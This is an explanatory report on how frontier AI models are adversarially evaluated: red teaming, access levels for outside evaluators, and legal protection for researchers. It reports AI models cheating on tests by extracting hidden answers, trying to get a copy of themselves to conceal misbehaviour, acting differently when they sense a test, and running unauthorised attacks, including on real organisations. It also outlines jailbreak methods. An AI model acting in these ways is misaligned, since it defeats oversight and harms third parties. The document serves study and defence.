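# Who can run adversarial evaluations of frontier AI models, and how access shapes the risks that are found

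## What is an adversarial evaluation, and what does it take to run one?

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which the evaluator actively searches for inputs or situations that make an AI model fail, cause harm or show a dangerous ability. Developers, governments and outside researchers run these tests mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems with the best performance available or close to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. The results help a developer decide whether to release a model and what protections it needs.

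An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions that every model answers under the same rules, and a program usually marks the answers. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, values benchmarks as the only tests that allow easy numerical comparison over time and between laboratories. That comparison depends on keeping the questions the same. An adversarial evaluator changes them as she goes, using each answer to decide what to try next. If she finds no failure, someone with more skill, time or access might still find one. But a single confirmed failure refutes a claim that the failure cannot happen.

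In practice, evaluators combine automated and manual testing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, evaluators follow up with slower manual testing, and the most intensive tier can take several more weeks.

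Red teaming is the open-ended, attacker-minded part of adversarial evaluation. People and models both do it, often together. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in collaboration with the developer. President Biden's executive order on AI used a longer definition that includes the phrase "using adversarial methods"; Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reproduces it. Many people use the term for any AI test. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues against this, saying that red teaming is one phase of testing and that a legal duty to "red-team" with no shared definition would be wide open to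 interpretation.

### What evaluators look for

One kind of evaluation measures dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do without safeguards, such as help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Evaluators ask the model questions, give it hacking exercises, or have specialists probe it. They also run human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. For much of this work they want a safeguards-off version of the model, with refusals or output filters reduced (commonly a "helpful-only" model), because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls it a false negative when an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and a false positive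 when the evaluator overestimates what the model can do.

Stress-testing safeguards means trying to get past them while they are switched on. Safeguards include the refusals a model learns in training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that detect misuse. An input that defeats them is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak is one pattern that works across many requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists some of the methods in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), including long conversations that gradually wear down a model's limits, requests that fall where two policies conflict, and chemical compounds written in an unusual notation. The Forum concedes that results depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity, and that the worst attacks may surface only after release.

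Evaluators can test for misaligned behaviour without posing as malicious users. They give the model an ordinary task and watch whether it lies, does things nobody assigned, or sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms when a high score would count against it. These tests are called propensity evaluations because they measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Much of the evidence comes from the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, which developers often hide from ordinary users.

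Agreed methods are least developed for evaluations that depend on the tester's ingenuity. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, excludes both red teaming and propensity tests from its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Together, the two guides offer plenty on automated capability tests but much less on evaluations that need ingenuity.

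The remaining kind of evaluation tests a developer's own argument that its model is safe. That argument may appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards, or in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Reviewers rerun key tests, ask whether those tests measure what the developer thinks they measure, and look for inferences that do not hold. The Frontier Model Forum classes this as "confirmation", separate from adversarial testing. That seems right for a review that only checks paperwork, but a reviewer who looks for the argument's weakest step is treating it much as a red-teamer treats a filter. One flaw on the Forum's list is treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed individual sections of the developer Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in this way. Brundage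 and colleagues want broader audits, in which outsiders with access to non-public information examine a company's practices as well as its models.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a retailer wants to put a customer-service agent on its website. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through several steps by itself, and this one can look up accounts and orders. The retailer needs to know whether the agent will reveal one customer's private records to someone else who tries hard enough to get them. The case and its figures are invented.

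The evaluator starts by stating the claim to be tested. "The agent protects privacy" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that a persistent caller with no technical skill, who has failed the identity check and can send up to twenty messages, obtains another customer's address or order history in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Writing that claim requires a threat model, which describes who would attack, by what route and with what resources. The evaluator therefore needs someone who knows how fraud against call centres works. Without a stated claim, people can read almost any result as support for what they already believed. UK AISI guards against this through preregistration, in which its staff write and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model.

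Then she has to obtain the model with the same instructions, tools and filters that customers will get. Black-box access shows only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or its internal activity. A version without safeguards would also be useful, because it would show whether the model itself keeps the secret or a filter blocks the leak. An evaluator who gets none of this has to use the commercial product, where, as Charnock and colleagues point out, guardrails can obscure the model's real abilities and usage limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. She must also record who serves the model, because two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and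 Science.

To build the scenario, she sets up a sandbox, an isolated copy of the retailer's systems, and fills it with fictitious customers. The model also needs what OpenAI calls the harness: the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that let it carry out a task. Any of this can break without anyone noticing. If the account look-up fails, for example, the agent passes only because it has no records to leak. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* therefore requires proof that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of the test, plus a manual check of the logs for tool failures. Here she would confirm that a customer who passes the identity check can get their own records. The data should also be realistic, because a database full of people called "Test User" may lead to evaluation awareness, in which the model recognises that it is being tested and perhaps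 behaves better than it would on the website.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In an adversarial evaluation, the evaluator is trying to draw out a weakness. For example, she might play a husband whose wife is in hospital, then a supervisor in a hurry, and ask for a street name early on and the house number ten messages later. A second model can write hundreds of variations. Elicitation takes skill and time, and an evaluator short of either will probably report a false negative. OpenAI advises matching the test to the adversary, because a weak attack supports only a narrow claim about weak attackers, while an unlimited budget can exaggerate the danger.

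An evaluator can also tune an attack so closely to a few records that it fails on all others. For automated capability tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using two to five items for first exploration, roughly 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, left unseen until tuning is over, for the reported score. A similar split would help her catch overfitted attacks in an adversarial evaluation.

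Next, she repeats the attacks, which takes computing power, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If the agent leaks in a proportion *p* of conversations and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that leaks once in 200 conversations, five times the permitted rate, has a 61% chance of getting through 100 conversations without a leak. To support the retailer's claim at the usual 95% confidence level, she needs about 3,000 conversations with no leak. Even then, the result applies only to the mix of attacks she tried, and one she didn't think of might still succeed.

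The evaluator then has to grade 3,000 transcripts, which would take a person 150 hours at three minutes each. They first write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an output, which might separate revealing a full record from revealing one detail or confirming that a customer exists. Without a workable rubric, two graders may count different things as leaks, and the failure rate then depends on who grades the transcripts. A program can search for the fictitious addresses, but it will miss an agent that replies "yes, that's right" when a caller guesses one. A model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, can catch that case, provided people have checked a sample of its verdicts.

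To interpret the score she needs the full logs and a baseline. Perhaps trained human staff, facing the same callers, give away a record once in 100 conversations, in which case an agent that fails the claim could still be an improvement. She also has to rule out results that arose for the wrong reason:

- The attacking model may have typed the address itself and scored a "leak" when the agent repeated it. Researchers call this sort of shortcut reward hacking.
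- The agent may have refused everybody, verified customers included, which gives a perfect privacy score and a useless product.
- The attack scripts may have been on the public web when the developer trained the model. This is contamination, and it could make the agent look robust when it only recognises old tricks.

An evaluator who skips these checks can be wrong in either direction.

The last step is to write the report, which OpenAI recommends should cover the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. The evaluator may reasonably hold back the wording of a successful attack until the retailer has fixed the fault. She also needs permission to publish. Some contracts give the developer a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the report before publication. Readers of the redacted version may be unable to judge what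 is missing. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports if the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full text.

### Who does the testing

The same steps produce different evidence depending on who takes them. A developer that tests its own model has access to every version, the internal records and the engineers who built it, but it also has a release date to meet. In a keynote covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that under the usual arrangement "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

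A third-party evaluator is anyone outside the developer who tests its models, with or without its agreement. Some are contractors whom the developer pays for expertise it lacks, such as virology, or for extra staff in busy periods. The Frontier Model Forum regards such work as an extension of the internal team, less concerned with judging the developer's claims. The developer generally decides what contractors test, so if they don't report a hazard, the reason may be only that nobody commissioned a test for it.

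Other evaluators are independent bodies, such as UK AISI and METR, that the developer admits by agreement. They bring their own methods and may see a model before release, though Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. An embedded evaluator, which OpenAI calls an "embedded assessor", works inside the developer's offices or systems. These evaluators are independent to varying degrees. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it disclosed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

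Finally, some outsiders test without any agreement, usually through an ordinary account. They choose their own questions, and no developer edits their findings. But they rarely get a version with the safeguards off, they normally start after release, and the company may close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a promise, by contract or in law, not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith. In the retailer's case, an outside tester could not ethically go after strangers' records, but she could open two accounts of her own, log in to one, and try to get the agent to give her the details of the other.

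## What can evaluators find at each level of access?

Most outside evaluators have the same access as any customer. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues reported that a select few had early or privileged access to models, and that hardly anyone outside the developers could look at a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues detail what evaluators could be given instead. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to work, which developers provide in different amounts. For example, a developer might let an evaluator retrain the model but give her five days and no documents.

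The taxonomy is based on published evaluation reports, existing standards, research on open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and conversations with experts. Its options are grouped into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which are intended to interpret the word "appropriate" in the EU's rules on evaluator access.

### The three access levels

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
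|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers through an interface; versions from different points in training; a safeguards-off version; the raw chain of thought; filters that the evaluator can switch on and off | The model's standing instructions and tools; which dangerous topics the training data includes or leaves out; the safeguards and how well they perform; bare assertions about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
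| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks its words; the probabilities it assigns to them; the filters' verdicts | All of AL1, plus the settings under which the model runs and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus the model's internal activity; further training towards a goal that the evaluator defines; the filters themselves | All of AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

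With AL1, an evaluator can find out whether the model does something harmful when asked, and whether its training or filters normally prevent that. A clean result is weak evidence of safety, because she can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues expect AL1 to reveal mostly obvious vulnerabilities. They add that methods limited to inputs and outputs have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. They also blame a shortage of time, although their own definition of AL1 allows 20 business days. Their pessimistic account seems to fit the access evaluators get today better than it fits AL1.

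With AL2 access, an evaluator can test whether a little further training would bring out an ability, and measure how close the model came to an answer it never gave. This should remove many false negatives, but probably not all, since the evaluator may train on the wrong examples or the model may continue to hold back after the training.

At AL3, an evaluator can check whether a model's internal activity matches its outward behaviour, and compare the developer's claims with the developer's own transcripts. Charnock and colleagues think AL3 likely gives the most accurate results, but their evidence comes from open-weight models, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. Even complete access doesn't help evaluators find a hazard that nobody thinks to test for.

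The access-level labels do not yet have fixed meanings. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but moves the raw chain of thought up to AL2. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" may or may not have seen the raw chain of thought, so she needs to list what she received.

### What each kind of access adds

Evaluators using the public interface can see how the product, including its safeguards, behaves for its users. This is the right way to test whether customers can get harmful help, but it usually happens too late to affect the decision to release.

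Testing a version of a model without safeguards lets evaluators tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. UK AISI used such versions to test OpenAI's models against a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and published the results in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newest model succeeded in all 12 attempts and that the public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks. A customer who tried the same exercise would presumably have got refusals, which can't be used to rank the three models' abilities.

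The result could still understate or overstate what the models can do. UK AISI presents it as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might improve on it. But a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended, and the network had no human defenders. The test also does not show whether an attacker could get past OpenAI's safeguards.

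The raw chain of thought helps an evaluator tell a real failure from a refusal or deliberate underperformance. If two models both score 40% on a test, their reasoning may show that only one of them was trying. However, a model can take something into account without writing it in the chain of thought.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on examples the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. It matters most when customers can also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could then try the same thing.

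AL2 also includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who samples answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, she can read that probability from a single query. The advantage shrinks in long agent tasks, because a model can succeed in many ways and no single probability covers them all.

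Internal activity consists mainly of activations, the numbers a model computes as it produces each word. Evaluators can train a probe, a small detector that searches the activations for signs of, for example, lying. They can also change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues cite studies that used such methods to find dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour that prompting had missed.

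Training records help an evaluator decide where to look. For example, if she knows how much hazardous virology got past the developer's data filters, she can target her tests accordingly. Transcripts of the developer's own tests might reveal that a reassuringly low score came from inadequate testing, or that the model had memorised the right answers. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

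One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. An evaluator with the entire training set could still miss a backdoor that would be visible in the model's activations, and an evaluator with every document but only a week will leave most of them unread. Log-probabilities are a partial exception because they reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which partly makes up for limited time.

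### The case for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) concludes that rigorous audits may need access to the model's internals and to information about its design and training. According to Hurel and colleagues' summary of the paper, an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can try only a limited number of inputs, biases the result by choosing them, and may mistake what caused a given output. The paper suggests providing further access safely through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or by bringing the auditor on site.

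A newer argument concerns evaluation awareness: if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same sort won't help, because it may recognise those too. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) is by Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, and draws on an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited o3's reasoning as it worked. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be under evaluation, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The two comparisons start from different rates, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

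Reading the chain of thought reveals evaluation awareness only if the model mentions its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning of its model Mythos Preview at a rate of 0.8%. Using probes and a related tool, it detected unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%. In separate work, Anthropic used a method that renders internal activity as text and found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time.

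Apollo asks for access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the activations. It also asks for steering controls, which some developers can use to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested so that it treats the test as real use. More generally, Apollo argues that outside evaluators should get whatever kinds of access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

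These experiments are good evidence that evaluators find more with deeper tools. They do not show that outsiders would find something the developer's staff had missed, since Anthropic produced the Mythos figures itself and OpenAI took part in the o3 work. The o3 experiment also required only control over the written reasoning, which is less than full white-box access. A probe can also be wrong, because "evaluation awareness" is a human interpretation of a pattern in the activations. And Apollo, which tests models before release for all the frontier laboratories, would benefit from the access it requests. But the objection to relying on CoT alone still holds, because an evaluator who can only read what the model writes cannot estimate how much the model left out.

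### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives a fair idea of what an outside evaluator can do with roughly AL1 access. OpenAI gave METR access through an interface to the final model and what it called a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a set-up guide for its Codex harness and updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire. METR did not list fine-tuning or internal activity among the access it received.

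METR ran the model on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of software tasks that it grades by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

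METR then had to decide how to count those runs, and the answer depended heavily on the choice:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

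Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a bug instead of doing the work. Discarding the run left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

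METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own test could not settle the question, METR had to rely on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI catches and reports fairly open misconduct, it would probably notice something worse too. METR would worry more about a successor with a much cleaner record, because it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says evaluators cannot settle this question with an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the company's internal systems, closer to an employee's.

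After Sol's release, an ordinary user could have set it similar tasks and, with care, might have spotted some of the cheating. She would not have had access to the raw reasoning, the version without guardrails or the incident reports. The cheating was not limited to METR's tasks. UK AISI found that every model it tested on its cyber evaluations attempted to cheat at least sometimes, where cheating means any prohibited or out-of-scope action in pursuit of the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

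### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people later install. In September 2026 UK AISI published a study of how often GPT-6 Astra carries out such attacks without authorisation during a security exercise. AISI tested the model before release, in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the cyber classifiers (filters that normally block this kind of activity) turned off.

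Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets elsewhere on the internet.

Access to the chain of thought can change how an evaluator interprets an attack. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval. An evaluator who saw only the messages might attribute those attacks to a misunderstanding. But in some cases Astra wrote in its chain of thought that the reply was probably automated, which makes that explanation less plausible.

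UK AISI says the main limitation is simulation awareness, meaning that Astra may have behaved differently after it noticed signs that its surroundings were fake. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, UK AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often the public product would do this, because OpenAI's standard safeguards should block it.

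OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post from a security vendor, quotes the company's launch announcement, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations and a score of zero covers only the situations tested. On 9 September, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Outside evaluators bring different tests, which is perhaps the most practical reason to give them access.

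Ordinary users could have found almost none of this. They could not test Astra before its release. Afterwards, the classifiers hindered their testing, and if they saw no attack, they could not easily tell whether the model had refrained or a filter had stopped it.

### Rate limits, short windows and silent updates

Evaluators who have formally been granted good access still run into practical obstacles. One is the rate limit, which caps how much a customer may use a model in a given period and is most restrictive in long agent tasks. In UK AISI's test on the simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. An evaluator limited to one run at a time would finish three runs of that length in a week.

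Short access periods also limit what evaluators can find. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, although UK AISI's automated tests alone normally take one to two weeks. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build the tools a particular model needs, or repeat a test that broke. Instead, they reuse the prompts and public benchmarks they already have, which are the tests the developer has most likely run itself.

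Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess the risk, and that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Before release, a developer may also change a model so much during a 20-day evaluation that the version evaluators test differs materially from the one customers get. Longer evaluation periods therefore require a promise to re-test the final version, or at least to disclose what changed. Independent replication also requires the developer to keep the old version available after replacing it.

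### Why developers limit access

A model without safeguards will do harmful things, which makes it useful to criminals as well as evaluators. The danger grows with the model's ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says safeguards for such a model must robustly prevent malicious actors from using it against hardened targets. Giving an evaluator a copy without those safeguards is an exception to that rule, so the evaluator's own security has to keep malicious actors from using it.

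Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, examine this concern most fully. They distinguish seven risks. An intruder might steal the model, learn enough about its training to rebuild it, tamper with it, or find ways past its safety controls. Someone might also expose sensitive material by accident, lose a password to an attacker, or keep access after the agreed period. They rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

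Permission to modify a model ranks as the most dangerous kind of access overall. Access to the model's internals is rated as carrying a high risk of theft, and access to its training data a high risk that someone will rebuild the model. Ordinary queries rank among the safest kinds of access, but a competitor can still collect answers in bulk and train an imitation on them.

The ratings are expert judgement, drawn from three workshops and consultations with 39 people in total. Google supported the project. The authors call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples come from outside evaluation. An exception is LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

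Hurel and colleagues match controls to the risks of access, and do not conclude that developers should refuse it. Their controls include isolated hardware for work with weights, logs of each session, credentials that expire automatically, vetting of staff, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. Charnock and colleagues think that measures like these put AL2 "clearly within reach" today. That may be a little optimistic, because by their own account log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. They also acknowledge that safeguards take staff time, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Neither problem looks worse than those banks and their auditors already manage, although AI models, unlike a bank's accounts, could be used to attack people.

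The best-documented accident of 2026 happened in July during a UK AISI cyber exercise, and it does not fit the theft scenario. The models' filters were off and they had a live internet connection, which OpenAI says let agents download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* points out that customers could not buy either model in the configuration UK AISI used. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that UK AISI had left the agents without any network sandbox.

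Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular mistakenly gave the models internet access, and they broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. Developers have had the same problem in their own tests. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of its internal evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

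The danger in these cases came from capable agents with an open network connection. Hurel and colleagues recognise misbehaviour by the model itself as a risk, but they concentrate on human actors. Nobody stole weights, none of the cases required white-box access, and AL1 already allows the safeguards-off versions that make such agents more dangerous. A developer who wants to prevent a repeat of the July incidents therefore has more reason to insist on isolated networks than to refuse access to activations, which an evaluator can study on the developer's own servers. UK AISI has since changed its security arrangements and said on 1 October that work remains. However, isolation makes a test less realistic. The Astra study ran entirely in simulation, and its main weakness is that the model may have detected this.

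## What may someone with an ordinary account test?

Someone with a paid account can type almost anything into a frontier model, but the leading developers forbid users to get around their safeguards, which rules out much adversarial evaluation. Enforcement is uneven, so many outsiders do it anyway, and their work has been useful. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that independent researchers found in released systems. For example, translating a forbidden request into a language with little text online could get it past GPT-4's refusals, and customers could remove a model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

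### What the terms forbid

To test whether a chatbot that refuses a question about poisons in English will answer it in Zulu, a researcher has to ask for something the developer doesn't want the model to provide. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit both "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They also allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only in a passage about training other models, and OpenAI does not define where benchmarking ends and safety testing begins. Asking five hundred harmless questions in Zulu is plainly benchmarking, but asking five hundred about poisons could be either, and she would be unwise to risk her account by assuming it is allowed.

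Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in material that the model reads) "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Anthropic says that triggering a filter is not by itself a violation, so a toxicologist who does so by accident should be safe. A researcher who repeatedly tries to bypass the filter without authorization is breaking the rules.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had in place in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails. The researchers conclude that the terms would prohibit independent work on breaking guardrails, whether or not anyone calls it red teaming. The rules can also be hard to find. Google had one set of terms for the Gemini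 interface, another for its APIs in general and a third for generative AI. OpenAI required its approval for national security uses, but the researchers found no link for requesting it.

### What happens to people who test anyway

Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement of its rules as often lax. But they knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (which made the chatbot Pi) and Midjourney (which makes an image generator) had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot judge how many cases there were or whether some of the bans were reasonable.

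The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when the company has blocked the researcher's credit card and email address. Southen is one of the paper's authors, so this is partly first-hand testimony.

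Many researchers worry less about the money than about losing their account, which they need for all their other work. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of a violation, or throttle, suspend or terminate their access, and it forbids banned users from returning through another account. Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Updated Privacy Policy to Include Identity Verification for Claude Users* reports that Anthropic also reserves the right to check the age or identity of consumer users from July 2026, which would presumably make it harder for banned users to return unnoticed.

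Appeals give researchers limited protection against bans. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they studied. Anthropic was not one of the three, but it now has an appeals process. Between July and December 2025, it reported 52,000 appeals against bans and 1,700 reversals, or about 3%. The figures do not separate researchers from spammers and fraudsters. The low reversal rate could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviews were cursory.

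Testers also face some risk of being sued. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who circumvent technical locks on copyrighted works. Both laws have troubled conventional security researchers. The nearest AI example in the paper is OpenAI's attempt to have the *New York Times*'s copyright suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's probing of the model amounted to hacking. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

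For some hazards, the test itself may be a crime. In the winter of 2025–26, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress photographs of women and children. Davidson and colleagues, relying on press reports, give a figure of at least 20,000 images from 25 December to early January. Users, rather than xAI's own checks, appear to have brought the problem to light. A researcher who wanted to measure how often Grok complied would have had to request images that are illegal in many places, and no promise from xAI could have protected her from prosecution.

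Unannounced updates also make it hard to explain why a result changed. If the Zulu question works in March and fails in April, an ordinary customer can't tell whether the developer changed the model, a filter or the interface.

Longpre and colleagues also report that some researchers chose milder topics, waited for others to go first or shared their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They admit that it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it cannot show how much research never happened.

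### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

In July 2023, several AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Longpre and 22 co-authors published their paper in March 2024, along with an open letter calling for a safe harbour. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

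The paper reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, a developer of language models for businesses. None offered researchers comprehensive protection. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for security research, such as work on unauthorised access to accounts or leaks of training data, but each company alone could decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere had no formal safe harbour, but it let people attack its model if they reported harmful outputs immediately. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, but according to the paper the scope was still ambiguous.

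"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue testers who follow agreed rules on disclosure. The company must not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. Testers must be able to justify their conduct afterwards, so a criminal who merely claims to be a researcher would not be protected, and the company could still enforce its rules against him.

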